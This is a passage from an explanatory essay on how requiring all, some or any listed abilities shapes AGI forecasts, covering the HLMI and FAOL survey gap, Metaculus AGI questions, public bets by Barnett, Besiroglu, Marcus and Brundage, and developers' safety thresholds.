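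A third possibility is that people read FAOL as requiring companies to adopt the machines, despite the instruction. That would add years, because employers, regulators and unions take time to adjust. But the HLMI question came with the same instruction, so this would explain the gap between the two forecasts only if people ignored the instruction much more often when thinking about occupations. They may well do so, since "automation of labor", unlike "machine intelligence", suggests people losing their jobs.

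The FAOL and HLMI questions also differed in what came before them. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI question had no such introduction. Most respondents did date four individual tasks somewhere in the survey, but these were chosen at random from a list of 39, and nobody asked respondents to think of the hardest task.

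The experiments may explain the difference between the HLMI and FAOL answers. HLMI respondents may have judged "every task" by how AI was doing on the tasks that came to mind, as Bar-Hillel's subjects judged seven draws by the 90% chance of success on one. FAOL respondents had just thought of a lagging component, which may have made possible failures easier to bring to mind, as support theory would predict. This explanation is an inference, because neither Bar-Hillel nor Tversky and Koehler studied AI forecasts, and Grace and colleagues mention the order of the questions only as something that could conceivably matter. Giving half of the HLMI group the FAOL introduction would be an easy way to test it.

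Even if the introduction is the cause, it isn't obvious which date to trust more. Thinking about the last occupation is the right way to date a conjunctive milestone, but a person who has just named the job they find hardest to automate may exaggerate how long automating it will take.

### One date for both questions

Adamczewski treats high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as two versions of the same question and combines them with equal weight. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also takes the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean, which is why his 80% date is earlier than both previous ones, 2110 and 2843. He is moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, but has very low confidence that using the median is.

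His main reason for a single figure is that people will quote only one number whatever the researchers publish, and they tend to choose the earlier one. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. In this small sample, six articles gave only the HLMI date of 2047, one gave both dates, and none gave only the FAOL date of 2116.

The weakness of a combined date is that it isn't an answer to either question. If the gap comes purely from wording, averaging over the two wordings is sensible, just as Grace and colleagues average over fixed years and fixed probabilities. But if some respondents had different events in mind, 2073 mixes forecasts of different events. Because the causes of the gap are unknown, publishing both dates side by side seems safer, even if people then quote the one they prefer.

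### Can "every task" come before one of the tasks?

The 2023 survey allows another check on whether the answers fit together. HLMI should never be likelier by a given year than any single task it includes. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected most of the 39 individual tasks to be feasible within ten years. These were the slowest, counted from 2023:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
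| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| HLMI (every task) | 24 |
| Solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics | 27 |

The forecast date for HLMI is three years before the one for the unsolved problems and only two years after the one for the publishable theorems, which leaves very little time for every task that isn't among the 39. The last of many uncertain dates should usually fall well after the expected date of any one of them, as the arithmetic of arrival dates showed. The forecasts are roughly what one would expect if people overestimate the probability of "all" events.

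This is not proof, however. People have not yet solved the long-standing problems, so machines could in principle outperform human workers at everything people now do and still fail to solve them. The publishable theorems are a fairer comparison, and the estimated date for HLMI is later than the date for those. A task also counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year, whereas HLMI requires machines that can do the work more cheaply than people.

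Sampling error is also a problem because each task got only about 250 estimates, from different random subsets of the respondents. A difference of two or three years could easily be chance. Averaging would not reverse the order of HLMI and a given task if every respondent considered HLMI less likely than the task in every year, because the average probability would also be lower for HLMI. The curve-fitting might shift the dates slightly.

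### Looser and stricter wordings

If researchers account for how many tasks a definition requires, requiring fewer should produce earlier dates. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers about when machines could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. For machines that could do every task, the equivalent dates in AI Impacts surveys were 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Dropping the hardest tenth of the tasks should remove most of the wait for lagging abilities, but it appears to have made no difference to the forecasts.

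An older survey used an even looser definition and got an earlier date. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance. The group medians ranged from 2040, for people who had attended AGI conferences, to 2050, for a group of the most cited AI researchers.

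That is about 20 years earlier than the HLMI date in the first AI Impacts survey, but the wording may not be the reason. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years at fixed probabilities, which tends to produce earlier dates. They also reported the median answer, and the mean was 2081. The respondents and survey years differed too, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the word "most".

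The definitions are also easy to mix up because both surveys use the term HLMI. RAND's review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap as an example of how framing changes answers, but it describes HLMI using Müller and Bostrom's definition, the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The gap is puzzling because both AI Impacts questions are about when machines will be able to do everything. If HLMI required only "most" professions, we would expect it to arrive long before "all".

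When a survey defines AGI loosely, some researchers say it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages are rough. The definition also doesn't specify k, the number of abilities required, so respondents may have disagreed partly because they interpreted "a wide range" differently.

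*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Like FAOL, this definition is conjunctive, but it sets a higher pass mark and leaves out most manual work. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that AGI by this definition will exist before 2100, and most panelists agreed that it will. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

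People quoting the 2050 date can easily leave out its condition, which is that arrival happens this century. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, and half of that probability falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, so the unconditional 50% date is later. The 40% is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The date is still decades earlier than the FAOL date of 2098, although each definition covers every occupation of some kind. The gap could be due to leaving out physical work, the absence of FAOL's introductory questions, or nearly a year and a half of further progress in AI. The surveys differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

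The same panel also forecast a single ability, which allows a cleaner comparison. Its median expert expects that by 2030 AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and its median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Both groups therefore put the full list of non-physical occupations about two decades after one demanding software milestone. They leave much more time for the slower abilities than the HLMI respondents, who put "every task" only two years after publishable theorems. Metaculus has for years run questions that list the required abilities explicitly, so forecasters can see which ones AI has yet to achieve.

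## Forecasting questions that require every listed ability

The best known of these questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which has attracted about 1,800 forecasters since January 2020. A system qualifies only if it can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which it has to convince judges that it is a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
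- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages
- learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

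These terms come from an early version of the Metaculus question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Metaculus called such a system "an artificial general intelligence" in that version, but now calls it "weakly general".

A single system has to do all four. It must be integrated enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or report on its progress while it plays the game, so a company can't qualify by wiring four specialist programs together. Its training data must also include fewer than ten SAT exams, and it must learn the game using only the screen and the standard controls.

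### Which abilities have arrived

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who helped popularise the phrase "jagged frontier", counted three of the four as done. He named a different OpenAI model for each, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

| Component | First system credited | Year | What the evidence lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 | 2025 | A test in the Loebner format |
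| Winograd-style test | GPT-3 | 2020 | A score of 90% on a robust version |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | 2023 | Proof that it met the conditions on images and training data |
| Montezuma's Revenge | None | – | A run under the question's conditions |

The evidence for the first three is weaker than "done" suggests, and Blockchain.News itself warns that independent confirmation varies. A trader describes the experiment behind the Turing test result in a comment on *AGI When?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the real person 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people, but each conversation lasted only five minutes.

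GPT-3's date is the least certain. The criterion calls for a hard data set such as Winogrande, and a good score on the original Winograd problems wouldn't be enough. Later models have probably passed 90%, so the doubt is mostly about the year.

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the 90th percentile on the SAT, above the required 75th. But a model trained on a large part of the web may well have seen more than the limit of ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't check because AI companies rarely publish their training data. On a strict reading, this component could stay unproven for every large model, however good it is at school mathematics.

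GPT-4.5 can presumably do what its two predecessors could, so the single-system requirement probably isn't preventing the question from resolving. But the list credits each of the three models with only one test, so it doesn't show that any one model can pass all three.

### Is the game really the last hurdle?

Most people who comment on the question think so. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the other three criteria as long saturated. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on No because of Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system clause.

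*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) disagrees, arguing that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can change the questions to suit the opponent, whereas SAT questions don't depend on who is taking the test. GPT-4.5's later result weakens this argument, but five minutes gives a judge little time to be adversarial.

The Operator essay's author thinks this OpenAI agent, which controls a computer, already satisfied the game criterion as originally intended. The evidence is a test on a much simpler platform game, which the author made with Claude 3.5 Sonnet so that the agent's poor vision would matter less. Operator worked out what most of the objects did, then got stuck on a ladder and finished only after four corrections from its user. The author concedes that the real game's visuals and controls seemed far beyond Operator.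 The test is therefore some evidence that Operator could learn a game's rules, but hardly any that it could explore 24 rooms.

An unmet component can mean that AI failed the test, that nobody ran it, or that nobody can run it any more, and this list has examples of the last two. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the Loebner Prize ended after its 2019 contest, which used a new format without judges. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the actual medal and resolved as Ambiguous. The weakly general question is less affected because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but somebody still has to organise an equivalent test, and somebody else has to agree that it is equivalent. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters and a 60% forecast, and was closed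 but unresolved in December 2024.

Nobody has withdrawn Montezuma's Revenge, but interest in it may have faded. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) asked how well machine learning would do at the game by February 2023 without built-in knowledge of it. The median forecast was about 1.08 million points, but the answer was 43,791. This was the lowest value forecasters could choose, so the record had apparently not moved in two years. The game may have been too hard, or researchers may have moved on to other things. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, how many rooms the best program explored, or how long it practised.

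Newer general models make the second explanation more plausible. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in about 24 hours, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

The Portal run would have broken the rules for Montezuma's Revenge, though, because Portal stayed paused while the model thought, and the model received its character's position as well as screenshots. Pausing would help a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires timed jumps. Astra might be able to explore all 24 rooms without this help, but there seems to be no public record of anyone trying this under the question's conditions. Montezuma's Revenge is therefore the component most likely to be lagging, but the lack of a demonstration doesn't show that AI can't do it.

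### How the forecast moved

The forecast has swung widely. In February 2021, the community forecast was 2036. The Decoder later reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. January 2026 has passed, and the question is still open.

The table shows the median for this question and for a stricter one, "the first general AI system", which requires a different list of abilities. The middle column gives the range that contains the middle half of the probability.

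| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Middle half | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | July 2032 |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | – | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | November 2030 |

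(The general AI figure for August comes from the 9th of that month.)

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later between August 2025 and June 2026, and in July it was later still, at August 2028. AI was improving quickly during this time, as shown by the jump in ARC-AGI-2 scores from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5.

A forecast date can move later simply because time passes and the system doesn't arrive, so the medians don't establish that the "all" rule was responsible. The rule may still be responsible, if forecasters saw AI advancing rapidly on everything except one old video game. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 9 January 2026. Anyone who held that forecast and then learned only that no such system had arrived by June 2026 would have to rule out the earlier dates. Using linear interpolation between the published quartiles, that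 removes about a third of the probability and moves the median to about May 2029.

The actual median in June 2026 was almost a year earlier than that. So the long wait alone is enough to explain the move, and any other news in those months seems to have made the forecasters more optimistic on balance. This is a rough calculation, since people join and leave the forecast and the quartiles give little information about the distribution's shape between them. But it shows that a later date needn't mean anyone became more pessimistic about AI.

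From late October 2025 to June 2026, the median forecast date moved about eight months later, so the expected wait stayed at two years throughout.

By 26 October 2026, the date had instead moved to 3 September 2027, more than nine months earlier than in June, and the date for general AI had moved more than two years earlier. Waiting can't explain a shift to earlier dates. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is an obvious possible cause, but Metaculus doesn't give a reason. The stricter general AI question also moved and doesn't include Montezuma's Revenge, so news about AI in general seems a likelier cause than news about the game.

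Metaculus lets users attach "key factors" to a question and vote on them, but these are little help here. In October 2025 the factor with the most votes was a Chinese war over Taiwan, listed as making weakly general AI arrive earlier. The second was an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, listed as making it arrive later. A serious factor, about agents completing long chains of steps, had one vote.

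Blockchain.News' *GPT45 AI News List* (2026) repeats another of Mollick's observations, that forecasters in early 2026 expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. The result depends heavily on the starting date, because in February 2021 forecasters expected weak AGI in 2036, much later than they did in early 2026.

### "All" of the abilities, but "any" route to Yes

The early version of the question required all four abilities (k = 4) but accepted either of two ways to establish them (k = 1). Someone could demonstrate a system that met the criteria, or its developers could make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system could meet them. If people disputed the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing would vote, and two of the three votes would decide it.

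The question resolves as soon as any route succeeds, so adding a route can bring the date forward but can't delay it. The developers' statement is the important route, because a company can make it without running all four tests in public.

That helps when tests are missing. In the earlier example, missing tests gave an "all" question an 18.5% chance of being impossible to resolve. If developers made a credible statement in half of those cases, the chance would fall to about 9%.

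The same route weakens the list's protection against false passes. Suppose no system has any of the four abilities. Four separate tests would almost never all go wrong, but a single overconfident statement can cover all four abilities. If there is a 5% chance that a company makes such a statement and people believe it, the question has a 5% chance of resolving wrongly, compared with 0.0006% for four separate tests in the earlier example.

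The vote can correct this only if somebody objects. It can also loosen the criteria, since a panel might accept a five-minute Turing test as close enough. One trader refused to bet on Manifold's question about weak AGI by the end of 2025 because its outcome depended on agreement among industry experts, whom the trader considered biased.

The early version also sets the resolution date as the first day the public could read about the system and its capabilities, even if the judgment comes later. If a panel decided in 2028 that a model from 2026 had met all four criteria from the start, the question would resolve to 2026. A system may therefore already have qualified while the question is still open.

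Forecasters may have taken backdating into account. On 26 October 2026 the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so they put a quarter of the probability on dates more than a month in the past. Some of this probably came from old forecasts that people had forgotten to update. But with backdating, a past date can also be a sensible prediction.

### A stricter list

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened seven months after the weaker question and also requires one system to meet four criteria. Manifold's question of the same name copies those criteria and describes the tasks as "completable by at least some humans", whereas the early version of the weaker question's list described its tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person.

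The Turing test now lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also answer exam questions across many subjects, solve job-interview programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions. On the exams, it must average 90%, which lets strong subjects compensate for weak ones, and score at least 75% in every subject, which limits how much they can compensate.

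The forecasts for the two questions were just over five years apart in August 2025 and a little over three years apart in October 2026. Both questions require every listed ability, so the gap comes from which abilities are listed and how high the pass marks are.

Despite the names, the lists allow a system to count as general AI without counting as weakly general AI. It could pass the long Turing test, the exams and the programming problems, and build the car, but still be unable to explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. This seems unlikely, since a system that can build the car should be able to learn an old video game, but the questions could easily resolve that way if nobody tests the system on the game.

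### One long test instead of a list

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, wrote a list of criteria for AGI but later called that definition out of date and proposed a single test instead. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) takes its name from his three conditions. "Long" means that the conversation lasts at least two hours; "informed" means that the judges and human participants all have expert knowledge of current AI and the ways it fails; and "adversarial" means that everyone involved does their best to make the AI lose.

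An expert judge can have much the same effect as an "all" rule, even without a list of required abilities. A judge who knows that a model loses track of objects, or forgets what happened an hour ago, will test that weakness directly, and two hours is enough time to test many such weaknesses. In a multiple-choice exam, by contrast, a model can make up for one bad topic with several good ones.

The pass mark is easier to meet. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, it passes if half of the judges rate it as more human than one of them.

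The test also can't measure every ability. Barnett's terms allow any format that includes natural language, so a trial could be text-only, and judges could then ask how to fold a shirt but couldn't watch the system do it. The AI has to hide any abilities above human level, because the judges will know what it is if it instantly multiplies two twelve-digit numbers.

In October 2025 the forecasters expected an AI to pass this test in May 2029, between the dates for weakly general AI (October 2027) and general AI (June 2033). The comparison is loose because only 175 people had forecast it, about a tenth as many as the other two.

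### Why require everything?

The main argument for requiring every ability is that it keeps a narrow system from counting as general. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) defends the weakly general question this way. It accepts that passing the four tests is easier than being fully human-level, but argues that a system would need some impressive general intelligence to succeed in "so many unlike domains". A program that can only play Atari games would fail the other three tests, however well it plays.

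The list's own history supports this. If Mollick's attributions are right, the same four components would have given these dates under other rules:

| Rule | Date met | System |
|---|---|---|
| "Any" | 2020 | GPT-3 |
| "At least two" | 2023 | GPT-4 |
| "At least three" | 2025 | GPT-4.5 |
| "All" | Open in October 2026 | – |

The last two dates assume that each model kept its predecessors' abilities. Few people would say that general AI arrived in 2020 because a language model could work out what pronouns referred to, so the "any" rule would have failed badly. It is less clear whether "at least three" would have failed, and people who think GPT-4.5 was already weakly general may prefer that rule.

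The argument works only if the domains are really different. The Turing test, the Winograd problems and the SAT all suited large language models, and the same company's models met all three requirements within about five years. Because one method was enough for all three, they provide less protection than three independent checks would. Montezuma's Revenge differs most from the other components, so it is the main reason the question is still open and the main obstacle to a purely text-based system qualifying. Dropping it would resolve the question sooner, but would also remove most of the variety the argument depends on.

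Even the stricter list may admit some narrow systems. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives the example of a rigid model that passes all four tests but can't develop new abilities. Traders put the chance that the list will prove too weak at 76%. That number is weak evidence, because the market is tiny and its creator will resolve it by personal judgment, but the objection is reasonable. An "all" rule guarantees only the abilities on the list, so a system that meets it can still lack one that nobody thought to include.

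## Bets and safety thresholds that need only one or some abilities

Some people who bet on AI progress have used looser rules than "all", so that one unmet requirement, such as playing an old video game, couldn't delay the result. In April 2022 Matthew Barnett, who also proposed the long Turing test, and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 with people who thought AGI was close. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* responded to a claim in another post that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones and would lose as soon as any two occurred before the deadline.

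Barnett later went through the list and explained what was wrong with his predictions:

| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Random guessing already scores 25% |
| A training run for one model that uses over 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion of computing | The existing trend would get there within a few years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are simple |
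| Over 80% of the competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass its tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Possibly easier than he had been told |
| A robot that loads a dishwasher and puts the dishes away at near-human speed | He still thought this prediction was right |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by a self-driving Tesla | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

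Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost their bet if at least two of seven milestones were met, but one of the seven, a billion-dollar training run, measures spending rather than ability. They could therefore have lost because of one expensive model and one good exam result. The exam milestone itself has an "all" requirement, since a model had to score over 80% in each of MMLU's 57 subjects.

### How the bet ended

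Two people accepted the bet with Barnett and Besiroglu, who staked $500 against each of them. Tomás B. bet $500 with a deadline of 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 with a deadline of 1 January 2030. At those odds, Barnett and Besiroglu would profit on average from the 2030 bet if the chance of two milestones being met was below 75%. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose it, but that the odds made it worth taking.

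The required number made a big difference to how sceptical they had to be. If the seven milestones were independent and equally likely, an even-money bet would be fair at these probabilities:

| Milestones needed for them to lose | Chance of each milestone |
|---|---|
| One | 9% |
| Two | 23% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 50% |

Anyone who gave each milestone a 30% chance should have refused the bet as written, but accepted it if it had said "three" instead of "two". The real milestones weren't independent, because a model that improves at MATH will probably improve at the IMO too. If all seven arrived together or not at all, the fair figure would be 50% in every row.

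Within months, Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 deadline and 25% for 2030, which is exactly break-even on both bets. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, and both paid.

They conceded before anyone had shown that two milestones had been met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for example, but an average doesn't show that it passed every subject. The concession looks sensible in hindsight, since AI models reached gold-medal level at the IMO in 2025, as *Hurtling through 2026* notes, although none solved that year's sixth problem. The other benchmark scores also seem to have been reached by then, while the dishwasher and Tesla milestones were apparently still unmet. A rule of "at least six" would have required one of those two.

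### What losing the bet showed

Barnett didn't think two milestones would amount to AGI. He wrote that there was "a huge gap" between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy. But he argued that all seven tasks would be very easy for an AI that was only a few steps from AGI. On this view, if AI couldn't meet even two of the milestones, AGI was probably not close, but meeting two wouldn't show that AGI was close.

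As an invented example, suppose someone starts with a 30% chance that AGI is close. If it is close, two milestones have a 95% chance of occurring by the deadline, and if it isn't, they still have a 60% chance. If they occur, the chance that AGI is close rises from 30% to 40%. If they don't, it falls to 5%.

One commenter argued that Barnett, having conceded, should accept the post's forecast of three to seven years. Barnett disagreed because the date depended on what people meant by AGI. His median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that gets very high scores on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he added that AI could be general and dangerous well before it transformed economic growth.

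The distinction between benchmarks and larger effects is reasonable, but benchmarks still carry some information. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark progress. It also notes that someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think high-level machine intelligence is far off.

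Other commenters objected to the offer itself, because someone who sees a 30% chance of dangerous AI has no obvious reason to accept a bet that makes money on average only if a related event is at least 50% or 75% likely. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so such a person should give them a probability much higher than 30%. His reply is fair for the exam milestones but weaker for the ones involving the dishwasher and the Tesla, because several commenters could imagine dangerous software arriving before competent robots.

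### Marcus's offer to Elon Musk

Gary Marcus chose a higher required number because he wanted his list to measure generality. In May 2022 Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, named five tasks that he thought AI would be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
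- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking to a user who isn't an expert
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Marcus argued that one or two wouldn't justify the word "general" in artificial general intelligence. In June 2024 he added that a single system must do all three, because three separate systems would not count as general. The original offer didn't include this requirement, so Musk could have argued that three specialised programs were enough.

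That argument never took place. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported that other people had raised the stake to $500,000 but Musk hadn't replied.

Cooking is the only physical task of the five. If the bet requires three tasks, AI can fail at cooking and one other. If it requires four, AI can still fail at cooking but must do everything else. If it requires all five, a robot must be able to cook, and robots were succeeding at only 12% of real household tasks in the figure cited earlier. Raising the requirement from three to five would therefore make a bet that is mostly about software depend on robotics.

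In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also showed a 96% forecast that more than two of Marcus's earlier proposals would come true before 2030. Forecasters gave the task involving a novel a 99% chance and the proof task a 90% chance. Meeting the "more than two" threshold can be likelier than completing the proof task because other tasks can count in its place. If the rule had required every task, the chance of meeting it could not have been above 90%, the chance of the proof task alone.

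Marcus has also used an "all" requirement in his favour. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he conceded that AI might do some of the things on another of his lists by the end of 2025, "but all of them?" When every item is required, a sceptic can be wrong about most of the list and still win.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

In December 2024 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agree that doing eight of them would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They left out physical tasks, partly so that unpredictable advances in hardware wouldn't decide the bet.

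They describe four tasks as ones an ordinary adult could do, two as expert work and four as close to the limits of the most proficient people. The order of their list suggests this grouping:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; master almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
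| Most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published proofs into a checkable form |

Only six tasks are outside the hardest group, so if eight tasks are required, AI must do at least two from that group. If seven are required, it needs only one, and if six are required, it needs none.

The effect on the odds could be large. Suppose each of the three prize-calibre tasks has a 20% chance by the deadline, each of the other seven has an 80% chance, and all are independent. These chances are invented, but they show how much one or two tasks can matter:

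| Tasks required | Fewest from the hardest group | Chance of reaching the number |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 72% |
| 7 | 1 | 42% |
| 8 | 2 | 14% |
| 9 | 3 | 2% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.2% |

With the same abilities and deadline, Brundage would be the favourite if the bet required six abilities and a clear outsider if it required eight. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17% chance of winning the real bet. Brundage was far more confident. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, odds that are fair only if he has about a 91% chance of winning. Both men promised to donate their share to charity whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities.

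A reader commented under the announcement that Marcus got a good deal, because hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. This is a good objection to using eight of ten tasks as a test of human-level AI, since most people would fail it even though they have general intelligence in the ordinary sense. Requiring six would avoid the problem, but AI could then win without doing any of the hardest tasks.

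The bet's terms address several problems that affected the Metaculus lists. A panel of judges decides the result. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as it is feasible at modest cost, which the announcement suggests could mean $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This rule protects Brundage from losing because a task has no commercial value. The bet rules out ten completely separate systems but allows some tailoring to each task, so its single-system requirement is looser than the one in Marcus's 2024 clarification.

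The proof task became easier in one way and stricter in another after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The papers may now use only results that are already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics, or that can be traced back to them with limited extra reading. But the proposed test requires a system to convert all 20 out of 20 papers correctly. A system with an independent 95% chance of converting each paper correctly would pass only 36% of the time.

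### Where the ten tasks stand

In September 2026, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as Marcus knew, according to a remark gleem quotes in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and wanted to see whether it could make progress on the tasks. Marcus is one of the two bettors and the judges have not ruled, so his count is an interested party's claim. By that count, changing the required number to six or seven wouldn't yet change the result.

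The public evidence is patchy and differs by task:

- **Films, novels and biographies:** AI can already produce fluent answers and summaries. The dispute is about whether it does so reliably without making things up, which the judges would have to test on new works.
- **Video games:** Astra used fewer actions than people on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, according to Live Science. That suggests it can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, though the benchmark's organisers say its closed puzzles don't capture the open-ended real world. The Portal run is weaker evidence, because it was slow and the model had help.
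- **Legal briefs:** Live Science quotes an executive at the legal software company Harvey, who compared Astra's approach to that of "a discerning lawyer". The praise comes from OpenAI's own announcement. On GDPx, the test of professional work described earlier, every model scored zero in law at launch.
- **Bug-free code:** AI can write long programs, but the task requires reliability as well as length. The later GPT-6.2 Astra did badly at software engineering on GDPx, which counts against treating this task as done.
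- **Books, screenplays and discoveries:** AI needn't win a prize, only reach the standard of one, so the judges' opinions will matter a great deal.
- **Proofs:** The Metaculus forecast of 90% was for success before 2030, two years after this bet ends. Success on selected proofs wouldn't be enough for the 20-paper test.

In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus wrote that he would be surprised if the model scored even five out of ten. gleem thinks most people would find the "ordinary adult" tasks harder than Marcus expects. If so, some of the zeros may be due more to a high pass mark than to AI lacking the ability altogether.

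### Safety thresholds as "any" rules

Unlike these bets, AI developers' safety frameworks can require a response to a single ability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" threshold, for models that could create new ones. A model that reaches High in any area needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

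A model needs special safeguards if it reaches a threshold in any one area, and the safeguards depend on the area. A High rating in biology calls for protection against biological misuse and doesn't imply that the model is dangerous in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risks and applied the biological safeguards, even though it didn't treat the model as High for cybersecurity or self-improvement.

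In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. The cybersecurity threshold applies whether or not Astra is Critical in the other two areas.

An "any" rule suits safety thresholds because one dangerous ability can be enough to cause harm. A model that could severely damage computer networks would be dangerous even if it couldn't cook or write a good novel. One commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer made a similar point, that an AGI might rule every country on Earth and still be unable to wash dishes. If three dangerous abilities were independent and each had a 10% chance of being present, a threshold that required any one of them would have a 27% chance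 of being met, while a threshold that required all three would have a 0.1% chance.

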